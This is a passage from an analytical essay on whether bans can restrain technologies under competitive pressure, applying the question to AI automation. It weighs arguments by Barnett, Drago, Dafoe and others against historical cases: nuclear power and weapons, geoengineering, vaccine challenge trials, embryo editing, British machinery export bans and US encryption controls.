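The second premise is important because Barnett and colleagues use it to explain which restrictions work. They argue that governments could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and dams also produce electricity at a similar cost. Nuclear weapons had no comparable substitute, and many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to prevent this.

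They place AI with the weapons, since machines could in principle perform any task. They also argue that AI designed to replace workers will beat AI designed to help them, using the example of cleaning rooms. A worker with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at the same time without any workers. They accept that assistance will be more common in the short run, while AI systems remain limited.

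Few technologies give an advantage as quickly as this premise requires. The Dupuy Institute, a centre for research on military history, has published a passage arguing that new weapons, except strategic nuclear ones, have altered the balance of power only after armies built them into new tactics alongside their other weapons. A country that invents a weapon may therefore spend years reorganising its forces before its rivals need to worry, and in that time the rivals can copy the weapon, find a defence or negotiate a treaty. The delay weakens the pressure to adopt immediately, but it doesn't remove the advantage.

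Drago disputes the idea that a technology either has a substitute or doesn't. For a long time nothing could replace fossil fuels at a comparable price. Governments and investors funded renewable energy before it could compete, and larger-scale production lowered its cost until it could. Barnett and colleagues might answer that solar panels spread widely only once they were cheap, as their theory predicts. But the panels became cheap partly because earlier subsidies had created buyers. If policy can produce a substitute, a technology that looks impossible to restrict today may be easy to restrict in thirty years.

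Drago hopes for something similar in AI. He argues that tools that help people work would have more individual customers than systems that replace them, so their makers would get feedback sooner and cut costs faster. He also proposes AI models that represent one person's interests, and powerful systems for narrow jobs, like AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. He admits that he cannot guarantee any of this will work. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, explained in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours why such plans are difficult. Someone has to identify two technically feasible paths and then predict the distant consequences of each. Investors would pay a great deal to know even one feasible next step, so they probably have not overlooked many good alternatives.

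### Competitors beyond the reach of the law

According to the third premise, there will always be some competitors for whom the expected sanction is close to zero. How much this matters depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose an authority fully controls 99 per cent of an industry and none of the rest. With the growth factors used earlier, 1.20 a year for those who use the forbidden technology and 1.10 for those who don't, the competitors outside its control need about 53 years to reach half the industry. If the technology lets them grow by a factor of 2.20 a year, they need less than seven. So a ban with a small gap in it can hold for decades against a modest advantage, but only for a few years against a very large one.

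The calculation assumes that the outsiders can grow this fast without selling to the other 99 per cent or buying anything from them. An authority that controls the main markets, or an essential component, can slow firms it cannot punish.

The historical support for this premise is uneven. Barnett and colleagues mention the Catholic monarchies that licensed and censored printing in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, and they count this as a failure because Protestantism kept growing. But those rulers were trying to steer the printing press by controlling what was printed, not to abolish it. The results also varied, with Protestantism making little headway in Spain and Italy, where the authorities watched printers closely, though persecution of Protestants must explain much of that.

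Silk-making is an older case that points the other way. China kept the techniques from spreading westwards for centuries, even though foreign demand for silk made them extremely valuable. They eventually reached Byzantium, which fits the conclusion that restrictions only delay the spread of a technology. But the delay outlasted several dynasties, so the rulers who enforced the restriction would not have considered it futile.

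Some critics object that the essay treats humanity's ability to coordinate as fixed, when it can improve. Governments have learned to write treaties with inspections, and better monitoring could make cheating harder to hide. Suppose an agreement not to build something has a 10 per cent chance of breaking down in its first decade. If the risk stays at 10 per cent a decade, the chance of a breakdown reaches 65 per cent after a century and keeps rising towards certainty. If the risk halves every decade, the chance of a breakdown never exceeds about 19 per cent, however long the agreement runs. The familiar claim that somebody will build it sooner or later therefore holds only if the risk doesn't shrink fast enough.

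Sceptics reply that global institutions may take centuries to improve this much, while the competition over AI will play out in decades. That may well be right, but Barnett and colleagues offer no evidence about how fast institutions change.

### What happens to those who abstain

Dafoe's military–economic adaptationism, which he developed in his doctoral research and named in 2015, supplies a mechanism for the fourth premise. He argues that military and economic competition forces people to take up the options that technology creates. This is his reply to historians who reject determinism, who often say that technology creates options but forces nobody to take them.

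He imagines several levels of selection. A small group can build whatever it likes, guided by its own ideas. But if it wants its way of life to last and spread, it has to compete with others for resources. Over a longer period it may also face an armed neighbour. When one group uses a new technology to become richer or stronger, the others must either adopt the technology or lose resources to that group.

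Competition seldom requires an actual war or bankruptcy to spread a technology. Aircraft designers test wings in wind tunnels to find bad designs without crashing planes, and rulers and managers likewise try to foresee a defeat and adopt the technology that would prevent it. Dafoe calls this vicarious selection. It makes the theory harder to check, because a historian who reads the records of such a decision will find people talking about national greatness or modern business, with no visible enemy forcing them to act.

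Dafoe chose Japan as a case in which the pressure was visible. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about two and a half centuries, shut out most foreign contact and restricted firearms. By Dafoe's account, they gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns until the country forgot how. Historians now say that gunmaking shrank and designs barely changed, but that villagers and local lords kept many old matchlocks. Either way, Japan fell far behind. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to come back with more ships. Within fifteen years the old regime had fallen, and the new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

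The case shows that the mechanism works but can be slow. The sea protected Japan for about two hundred years, while a kingdom on the Asian steppe would have had far less time.

Dafoe doesn't think determinism holds at every scale. He observes that scholars who study single inventions closely usually conclude that people's ideas and decisions mattered most, while those who study centuries of growth and warfare lean towards determinism. He compares them to scientists who study water, where wind and thrown stones cause the ripples but the Moon causes the tides. On this view, a law might determine which machines a country uses for thirty years but make no difference to whether the world has such machines three centuries later.

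The large-scale patterns are also harder to test, because there is only one history of the world, whereas a researcher can compare hundreds of inventions. The few societies that developed in isolation give mixed results. Dafoe's theory also complicates the fourth premise by placing the natural environment at a level above military and economic selection, since a society can defeat all its rivals and still destroy the conditions it depends on. Competition could favour a dangerous technology until it caused a disaster, as with the defective particle in Lewontin's mould.

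Keller, a self-described technodeterminist, doubts in *Water Above the Ocean* that abstainers always lose. Keller returns to the image of the stream and points out that much water never reaches the valley floor, because it sits in mountain lakes or has been frozen in glaciers for a million years. The Amish still farm without most modern machinery, and Thailand still has a king whom it is illegal to insult. The Amish can farm this way partly because they live inside a powerful modern state that defends them and mostly leaves them alone. This makes them a poor model for a country with hostile neighbours, but it shows that an institution can remove the pressure on which the fourth premise relies.

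Dafoe himself says that military competition has declined in the modern era and that this can change how selection works at the highest level. His mechanism also needs at least one rival who adopts the technology. Japan faced such a rival in Perry, who came from outside the shogun's authority. If every state able to build a weapon abstained, and each could verify that the others were abstaining, no such rival would appear. The fourth premise therefore depends on the third.

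### How much the conclusion leaves open

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defends what he calls the technological completion conjecture. It states that if scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. This is a much weaker claim than that competition prevails whatever the law says, because it sets no date or order of arrival and concerns capabilities, while most laws concern particular designs. The European ban on ordinary incandescent bulbs is consistent with the conjecture, for example, because homes still have electric light. Bostrom recommends trying to change the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before the dangerous ones they guard against.

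Barnett and colleagues leave less room for human choice. They grant that people can delay or regulate the use of a technology, but describe the one real choice as whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Drago finds this inconsistent, since something inevitable should not require recruitment, and compares it to Marx writing a pamphlet to bring about a revolution that he thought history guaranteed. The charge is not quite fair, because people can believe that an event is certain and still want it sooner, although they then accept that its date depends on human decisions.

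Drago and Dafoe disagree about how much choices can change when a technology arrives. Drago argues that choices brought modern AI forward by decades. Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when secrecy might have earned it more, and donors paid for OpenAI's early work without expecting a return. Dafoe thinks choices had less effect on the timing. Researchers had the main ideas behind neural networks long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful. Once they were, any doctoral student could run the experiments, so somebody would probably have made the breakthrough before long. Both could be partly right if cheap computing set the earliest possible date and early funders determined how soon after that the work began.

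Keller adds that how an outcome comes about can matter even if the outcome is inevitable. In Keller's view, Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada left slowly and peacefully, while the partition of India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

### Whether evidence could refute the argument

Drago objects that no evidence could disprove Barnett and colleagues' theory. They can say that a technology offered a decisive advantage if a society adopts it early, and that the advantage was small, a substitute existed or not enough time has passed if the society leaves it alone. They cite the substitutes for nuclear power, and they argue that human cloning has been feasible for only about one generation and would take many decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a meaningful advantage.

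Each explanation is reasonable on its own, but it is a problem to choose one after learning the outcome. Biologists faced a similar old complaint, that "the survival of the fittest" is true by definition. The solution is to estimate a technology's advantage before anyone knows whether a ban on it has held. Engineers can often do this from trials and production costs, and armed forces from war games.

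Time is harder to deal with, because a determinist can describe any ban still in force as a delay that hasn't ended yet. It helps to compare how likely bans are to fail each year. A ban with a 2 per cent annual chance of failing has even odds of failing within about 35 years, while one with a 0.1 per cent chance takes almost 700 years to reach even odds. Both bans fail eventually, but few legislators would reject the second for that reason.

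Dotson (2015) studied how citizens come to see certain technologies as unavoidable, and treats this belief as an obstacle to democratic control. The belief may also produce some of the evidence for it. A government convinced that a ban must fail will spend little on inspectors, and the ban will then fail. Anyone who counts failed bans should therefore also ask how seriously the authorities tried to enforce them.

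With these precautions, the conditions that Barnett and colleagues name become predictions that historical cases can contradict:

| Condition | A ban should soon fail if | A ban may last if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the advantage | Adopters become much richer or militarily stronger than abstainers | Adopters gain little |
| Speed | The gain arrives within a few years | The gain takes decades or longer |
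| Substitutes | Nothing else does the same job | An alternative works about as well at a similar price |

They leave enforcement reach off their list because they assume no authority has enough of it. In the rival thesis, reach is one of the main causes. The two views therefore differ most over a technology that meets all three conditions for failure while the authorities can still reach nearly everyone able to build it. If competition prevails regardless, a ban on that technology should collapse within years, however strictly the authorities enforce it.

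## Technologies held back despite strong incentives

Restraint is a lasting decision not to develop or use a technology, made because of a rule or norm by people who could go ahead and would gain by it. Many unused technologies don't meet this definition. Some were only delayed and later arrived in much the same form. Others went on sale and lost to something buyers liked better, or never attracted much interest.

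*Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, includes some technologies that seem to have been held back despite strong incentives and others that seem to have failed commercially. The flying shuttle appeared only in 1733, after five thousand years of weaving, apparently because nobody had seen the opportunity earlier. Electric cars sold about as well as petrol cars in the United States in the 1900s and then declined. Maas attributes the decline to drivers who thought petrol engines more masculine and wanted to go touring, but electric cars also had a short range and took hours to recharge, so this case looks more like a commercial failure.

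For centuries, investors in England did not build mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. They had the means and a reason to build, and only this belief stopped them. The case passes the test even though no authority could have punished them for building, because people respond to the sanction they expect.

### A survey of 160 candidates

Maas has described the survey behind the essay as a list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which need further analysis. It covers decisions made by one country or company alone, agreements among several, and restraint imposed by outsiders. Each entry has a rating for the strength of the restraint, and Maas calls these ratings subjective.

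The most striking examples are military. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. It is hard to say what military advantage Teller's bomb would have had over several smaller ones, so the incentive to build it may not have been strong.

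The third part of the test is harder to apply because, as Maas accepts in the Verfassungsblog essay, the reasons for a cancellation are often hard to recover. Sometimes officials thought a technology would not work or would cost too much, and sometimes they were fighting over budgets. Concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure was the real reason in only "a few cases". The number that pass the whole test is therefore probably far below 160.

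Some of the abandoned projects have also come back, either in a rival country or under a later government in the same country. In 1964 the United States cancelled a cruise missile powered by a nuclear ramjet, and in October 2025 Russia announced a long test flight of a nuclear-powered cruise missile. The United States ended Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for missile interceptors in orbit, in the 1990s, but ordered work on space-based interceptors again in 2025.

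### Scientists and ethics boards

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has examined fewer cases than Maas in more detail. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* also defines cases more narrowly, counting only those in which somebody expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. This excludes a company that drops a product because it might be sued. Jeffrey Heninger wrote the first three case studies, on geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials.

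Geoengineering here means putting reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates a direct cost of $1 billion to $10 billion a year and a worldwide benefit of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. No country has tried it. A country that paid for the scheme would share the benefit with everyone else, so the estimated net gain for one large country is only around $10 billion a year. The estimates assume that the side effects would be small, which nobody has shown.

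Governments lose little by waiting, since the particles would act within months or years and most of the damage from warming lies ahead. But as Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts points out, this doesn't explain why there has been so little research. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023), he writes that opponents object to experiments because nobody has shown that they are safe, which would itself require experiments.

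Scientists themselves did much to hold back geoengineering. Until 2006, an informal taboo kept publications on the subject to one or two a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning atmospheric chemist, published a paper on it, and by 2009 researchers were producing more than fifty a year. Most climate scientists still opposed the idea, public funders rarely paid for it, and environmental groups campaigned against individual experiments. Researchers planned two outdoor experiments between 2010 and early 2023, but neither took place. Law played a minor part because the relevant treaties predate the issue and have conflicting implications for it. The strength of such a norm depends on how far scientists agree. In 2025, ARIA, a British government research agency, announced funding for small outdoor trials.

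In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then expose them to the disease. This takes about two months and needs far fewer people than an ordinary trial, in which researchers wait for infections to occur naturally. More than 38,000 people offered to take part in such trials for COVID-19, but researchers ran one only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

AI Impacts' *Vaccine Challenge Trials* (2023) estimates that challenge trials would have taken two months, compared with four for the final trials of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, which began in July 2020. If the pandemic cost the United States $10 trillion to $22 trillion over 25 months, a two-month gain would have saved $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion, along with about 100,000 lives. A second method, which compares deaths before and after vaccination began, gives an estimate of only 20,000 lives.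 Another study, described in Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials*, estimated that challenge trials would have saved one to eight months and between 720,000 and 5,760,000 years of life worldwide.

The two-month saving is doubtful because it assumes researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020. They would have had to grow the virus to medical standards and find a safe dose, which AI Impacts itself says takes at least eight months. If they had started in January 2020, they would have been ready in September at the earliest and had results in November, when the ordinary trials also reported. Avoiding this delay would have meant preparing before the pandemic or exposing volunteers directly to patients, which would have been much riskier.

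Selling two months earlier might have brought either company billions of dollars in profit. The institutional review boards, the American ethics committees that had to approve a trial, had no such incentive. Congress created them in 1974 after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. A board faces disgrace if it approves a harmful trial but little criticism if it blocks a useful one. In the model by Alalawi and colleagues, regulators stopped enforcing the rules because enforcement cost them money and brought them nothing. Ethics boards have a reason to keep enforcing theirs, so their caution is likely to last.

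Researchers ran at least sixty challenge trials for other diseases between 1970 and 2018, so the profession never rejected the method outright. With COVID-19, what happened was closer to a delay in using the method than a decision to refrain from it.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power gives the clearest comparison between countries with different rules. In 1974 the French government responded to the oil crisis by adopting a large reactor programme without a parliamentary debate. Reactors now supply about 70 per cent of France's electricity. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. When a later government planned new ones, 94 per cent of voters rejected them in a 2011 referendum. Germany got about a fifth of its electricity from reactors in 2010, decided to close them after the Fukushima accident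 the following year, and shut the last in April 2023.

No federal law in the United States banned new nuclear plants, although a few states did, including California from 1976. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission repeatedly tightened its safety rules in the 1970s, sometimes while plants were under construction. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. By 2024 the country had completed only two commercial reactors begun after 1978, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

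Regulation was probably not the only cause. After 1973, demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had forecast, and high interest rates hurt projects that took a decade to build. But costs rose more gradually in France and did not rise in South Korea, so the technology itself did not make the American increase inevitable. Both countries also had state-owned utilities that repeatedly built similar plants, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of regulation.

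High costs and caution about nuclear power reinforced each other. Until about 1970, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity cut the cost of a new plant by a roughly constant fraction. Korzekwa argues that regulation and public opposition then reduced the number of plants built, so builders lost the chance to learn how to make them cheaper and safer. This left utilities with even less reason to order new plants.

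AI Impacts estimates the value that Americans gave up by asking what nuclear electricity would cost if US builders matched South Korean costs. A new American plant produces electricity at about $150 a megawatt-hour, of which construction accounts for 80 per cent, or $120. South Korean construction costs a quarter as much. The total would therefore fall to

$30 + $120/4 = $60 a megawatt-hour.

Electricity from coal costs $70 to $160 per megawatt-hour, and electricity from natural gas costs $40 to $70. The study assumes that nuclear power saves $20 per megawatt-hour over coal. Moving a fifth of US electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, from coal to nuclear would then save $16 billion a year. It would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution.

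Barnett and colleagues reply that governments could restrict nuclear power only because substitutes kept the economic cost low. The price of gas supports this argument. Between 2010 and 2022, the share of US electricity from gas rose from 24 to 40 per cent while coal fell from 45 to 20, so moving another fifth of the country's electricity away from coal would have meant replacing every coal plant. Compared with gas, the financial gain from nuclear power is close to zero. Gas would cause about 2,000 more deaths a year than nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, but that harm falls on the public rather than on utilities, so it gives utilities little reason to build nuclear plants. Korzekwa considers uncertainty over who could have captured the value of a technology the biggest reason to doubt all three case studies.

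Germany's decision was more expensive because the reactors already existed. According to research that AI Impacts cites, closing half of them raised operating costs by $1.6 billion a year, added climate damage worth $1.8 billion and caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. Avoiding accidents and waste was worth $0.2 billion a year. These are large losses for an energy policy, but $1.6 billion is less than 0.05 per cent of Germany's national income, too little for a rival to have overtaken Germany by keeping its own reactors.

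Nuclear power therefore shows that politics can keep rich countries on different technological paths for decades, as the second thesis predicts, but not that it could do so where one technology had an overwhelming advantage. Support for restraint has weakened as electricity has become more valuable. Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out law in 2025. Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) identifies technology companies that need constant power for data centres as the newest advocates of nuclear energy in the United States. By August 2026, federal support included executive orders and $17.5 billion in financing, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *The New Nuclear Delivery Model* (2026).

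### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a harder test because they offer a military advantage that no other weapon matches. In March 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990.

Kennedy was arguing for arms control and had reason to stress the danger, so the record of actual programmes is better evidence. In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. Ten countries have built a bomb, so roughly 70 per cent of these efforts ended without one. However, some were little more than studies, and a government that drops a study may never have wanted the weapon much.

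Other countries came closer to building a nuclear bomb. Sweden worked on one for years before giving it up in the 1960s. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under American pressure. Germany and Japan have had the necessary industry for decades. These countries pass the first part of the test, and most also pass the second because they had dangerous neighbours.

Several causes have together limited the spread of nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. Making a bomb requires uranium or plutonium and large, specialised plants, which inspectors can look for. Exporting countries also restrict the sale of equipment. Goswami (2026), in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, studied such restrictions in the nuclear, space, defence and computing sectors and concluded that their success depends on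 several factors that seldom coincide. A country that lacks a technology only because it was denied the means to build it has not exercised restraint.

American protection also mattered. An ally that expects the United States to retaliate on its behalf gets part of what a bomb would provide. An alliance can therefore substitute for a weapon, so Barnett and colleagues' claim that nuclear weapons had no comparable substitute is true only if the comparison is limited to weapons. But this protection depends on another country keeping a nuclear arsenal, so it could not support a world in which every country gave up nuclear weapons.

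The failures of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty fit the idea that the reach of enforcement matters. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined. South Africa joined only after dismantling its bombs, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test, though it had begun its programme while still a member. This pattern is partly due to selection, since governments that wanted a bomb had good reason not to sign. Even so, more than 180 countries have gone without nuclear weapons for over half a century, which is hard to explain if competition defeats every restriction within a few years. The treaty has been much less effective at limiting the weapons that already exist.

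### Human cloning and edited embryos

Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Many countries then banned human reproductive cloning, and the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. The United States has no federal statute that specifically forbids the practice. No one has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby, although Chinese researchers announced in 2018 that they had cloned macaques by the method used for Dolly.

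The absence of human cloning is weak evidence that societies can resist a strong incentive to use a technology. The successful macaque cloning experiment used 21 surrogate mothers to produce two healthy animals. Few doctors would accept that failure rate in people, even without a law against cloning. As Barnett and colleagues argue, cloning would also take decades to give anyone much of an advantage.

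Editing an embryo's genes could offer lasting benefits, because every cell in the child's body would carry the change and the child's descendants could inherit it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court convicted him of illegal medical practice and sentenced him to three years in prison, and in 2021 China added a specific offence covering such work to its criminal code. Apart from a third child from He's project, no other births from edited embryos are publicly known. The law did not prevent He's experiment, but his prosecution showed other scientists that they could be imprisoned for repeating it.

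Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that for about a decade, Congress has attached a clause of roughly a hundred words to its annual spending bills that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos. Nobody in the United States can lawfully begin a pregnancy with an edited embryo without the agency's permission. The Broad Institute also restricts the technology through its patents. It licenses two of the more precise editing methods but forbids licensees to use them for heritable changes.

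Several companies nevertheless set out to edit embryos. *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* (Glazer, Long and Marcus, 2025) reported that a San Francisco company, Preventive, was working towards the birth of an edited child with backing from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his husband, and from Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Long said in KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies* that Preventive was exploring the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, denied that the company had already found a couple to take part.

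Bootstrap Bio, a California company, was planning trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027, according to a Bloomberg report cited in the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*. After Manhattan Genomics collapsed, one of its co-founders, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics, which promised in March 2026 to work only in the United States. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reported that in September Origin was testing gene editors in New York on cells from donated embryos. Tie hopes to gather enough evidence to persuade Congress to drop the ban.

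| Company | Where it planned to work | Reported position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preventive | San Francisco, possibly the United Arab Emirates | Laboratory research; no pregnancy until it has shown the method to be safe |
| Bootstrap Bio | California, possibly Honduras | Closed in late 2025 |
| Manhattan Genomics | New York | Closed by March 2026 |
| Origin Genomics | United States only | Laboratory research in New York |

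WIRED attributed the two closures to money problems and internal conflict, in an article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. The ban may have contributed by removing the largest legal market and so making money harder to raise, but nobody has shown that it did. The plans for Honduras and the Emirates show how a national ban can send a project abroad, and the legal scholar Alta Charo told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism".

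The medical incentive is smaller than the companies' publicity suggests. Couples who risk passing on a disease can usually create several embryos by IVF and choose a healthy one. Editing adds an option only when every embryo would inherit the disease. According to a 2019 analysis cited by Undark, this applies to fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States across 19 genetic disorders. The need is greater in sub-Saharan Africa, where perhaps thousands of couples are certain to pass on sickle cell disease.

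Some of the enthusiasts instead want to edit embryos to produce taller or cleverer children, and that market could be enormous. But many genes and the environment shape intelligence, and nobody knows how to raise it by editing an embryo. Even a simple edit may miss some of an embryo's cells, and doctors cannot check every cell without destroying the embryo. The rules have held so far, but the technology isn't ready, so it is unclear whether they would hold if it worked.

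### Problems with the lists

Both collections start with technologies that people appear to have held back. Researchers at AI Impacts found candidates by brainstorming, reading and asking others, then picked promising ones to study. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint happens, but it cannot show how often restraint succeeds, because nobody has counted the attempts. Even if all 160 of Maas's candidates were genuine, the success rate could be 80 per cent or 8 per cent, depending on whether people had seriously tried to hold back 200 technologies or 2,000.

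Maas suspects that the list is too short. Histories cover weapons that were built and used, but a proposal that a committee rejected may survive only in an archive, if at all. Later historians may also assume that the rejected idea would never have worked. This is a fair reason to think that successful restraint is undercounted, but failed attempts can vanish from the record too, especially when a few scientists objected privately and nobody listened.

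Many of the cases are also recent. A ban with a 10 per cent chance of failing each year has a 43 per cent chance of surviving for eight years, about the time since He Jiankui's announcement. Its chance of surviving for fifty years is only about 0.5 per cent. We can therefore learn much more from the long record on nuclear weapons than from the short one on embryo editing.

### What the successes have in common

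In most of the stronger cases, the people who could block a technology did not profit if it went ahead. Ethics boards earn nothing from a successful vaccine, and the US nuclear regulator earns nothing from cheap electricity. The gains were often spread across the public, so no single company had enough at stake to fight hard for them. Pfizer did have billions at stake, but even it followed the usual procedure.

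Norms and law usually supported each other. Korzekwa thinks that if Pfizer had infected volunteers in defiance of the regulator, the loss of standing among doctors would have hurt the company more than a fine and could have threatened its existence. Accidents and scandals also strengthen norms. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Chernobyl and Fukushima, but the influence of these disasters is hard to measure because campaigners would mention them whether or not they had changed anyone's mind.

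Physical features also helped, because a reactor or an enrichment plant is hard to hide and few organisations can build one. In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas adds that countries have found it easier to abandon projects with a long and uncertain path to completion, no profitable products along the way and a single institution in charge. Maas thinks AI mostly lacks these features. Korzekwa also notes that a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine.

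How much leakage people can tolerate depends on the harm they fear. Someone who worries about nuclear waste can consider it a success if a country builds ten reactors instead of a hundred, because the amount of waste grows roughly with the number of reactors. Korzekwa points out that the same restraint would fail if a single instance of a technology could endanger the world.

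## Banned technologies that survived

Barnett and colleagues cite Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery and US controls on encryption in the 1990s as failed bans. Illegal drugs are a more familiar example. People also broke the treaty that ended production of the ozone-destroying gas CFC-11, but the authorities detected the cheating and largely stopped it.

### Spinning machines

Between 1695 and 1799 Parliament passed ten major laws to stop skilled workers from emigrating and machines from leaving the country. The laws covered trades including textiles, clockmaking and mining. The BBC's *Industrial espionage* describes laws of 1774 that banned textile workers from travelling to America and banned the export of textile machines or plans.

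Some smugglers shipped machines in parts under false descriptions, but emigrating workers who remembered how to build the machines were more important. Samuel Slater had been an apprentice at a Derbyshire mill run by a former partner of Richard Arkwright, who patented a water-powered spinning machine in 1769. Slater sailed for America in 1789, calling himself a farm worker and carrying no drawings. By the end of 1790 he had working machines in Pawtucket, Rhode Island. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, began building machines for the woollen mills of Verviers, in what is now Belgium, in 1799.

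The law could do little to such people once they had left. Under an act of 1718, an emigrant who ignored a warning to return within six months could lose British nationality and property, but this was little threat to a young mechanic who owned nothing. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) drew on the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated much of the effort, and found that the policy became more contradictory and less enforceable between 1780 and 1843. After 1824, for example, mechanics who knew how a spinning machine worked could legally emigrate, but they still couldn't take the machine with them. Parliament repealed the rest of the ban in 1843.

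By then the machines had become the dominant design in several other countries. The ban probably delayed this, but it is hard to say by how much. Twenty-one years passed between Arkwright's patent and Slater's mill, and America spent much of that time fighting Britain or recovering from the war. A German manufacturer had opened a mill modeled on Arkwright's near Düsseldorf by 1784. Around 1850 Britain still had more than half of the world's cotton spindles, though cheap coal and experienced workers explain that at least as well as the ban does. The ban may have hurt British machine makers, because foreign mills that couldn't buy from them learned to build their own.

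Parliament wanted to confine these machines to Lancashire, not suppress them, and every rival government wanted them too. The case is good evidence that one country can't keep a technique to itself once thousands of workers know it, but it is weak evidence about how a ban would fare if most industrial countries supported it.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The history of US efforts to control it was slower and more mixed than Barnett and colleagues describe. They write that the United States classified strong encryption as a munition, prosecuted developers and promoted a chip with a government backdoor, and that all this collapsed within five years.

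The munitions classification dated from the Cold War, when most encryption was done by machines built for governments, and few firms could make them. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary computer users strong encryption, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years but dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

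In 1993 the White House announced the Clipper Chip, an attempt to steer people toward telephone encryption that the government could unlock. The chip would have provided strong encryption, but two government agencies would each have held half of a spare key, which investigators could obtain with legal authority. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption while preventing investigators from using the spare key. Few people outside the government bought the phones, and by 1996 the scheme was effectively dead.

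The export rules also proved hard to apply to printed code. The State Department let a textbook containing encryption code leave the country but refused permission for a disk with the same code. PGP's supporters later exported the whole program as printed books, which volunteers in Europe scanned back into computers. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government in 1995. A federal judge ruled that computer code was a form of speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before a larger panel could rehear the case. Software companies had pressed hard for the change because they were losing foreign sales. Researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, 167 of which used strong encryption.

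The controls had worked much better on companies than on volunteers. Netscape, whose browser had most of the market in the mid-1990s, sold a version with 128-bit keys in the United States and one with 40-bit keys abroad. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try, so the domestic version had

2^(128 − 40) = 2^88 ≈ 3 × 10^26

times as many possible keys. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message protected by the export version in eight days, using about 120 computers. For most of the decade, then, strong encryption survived abroad as a niche product for people who went looking for it, while the browser that most foreigners used was weak. Some of that weakness outlasted the law. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

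The five-year figure fits the Clipper Chip, but the export controls lasted almost nine years after PGP's release. American firms still must follow some export rules on encryption.

### Drugs

Drug prohibition has lasted much longer than either of these policies, but heroin and cocaine still have millions of regular users. Some critics argue that the law also makes drugs more dangerous. In 1986 Richard Cowan, an American campaigner for legal cannabis, called this the "iron law of prohibition", meaning that stricter enforcement leads to harder drugs.

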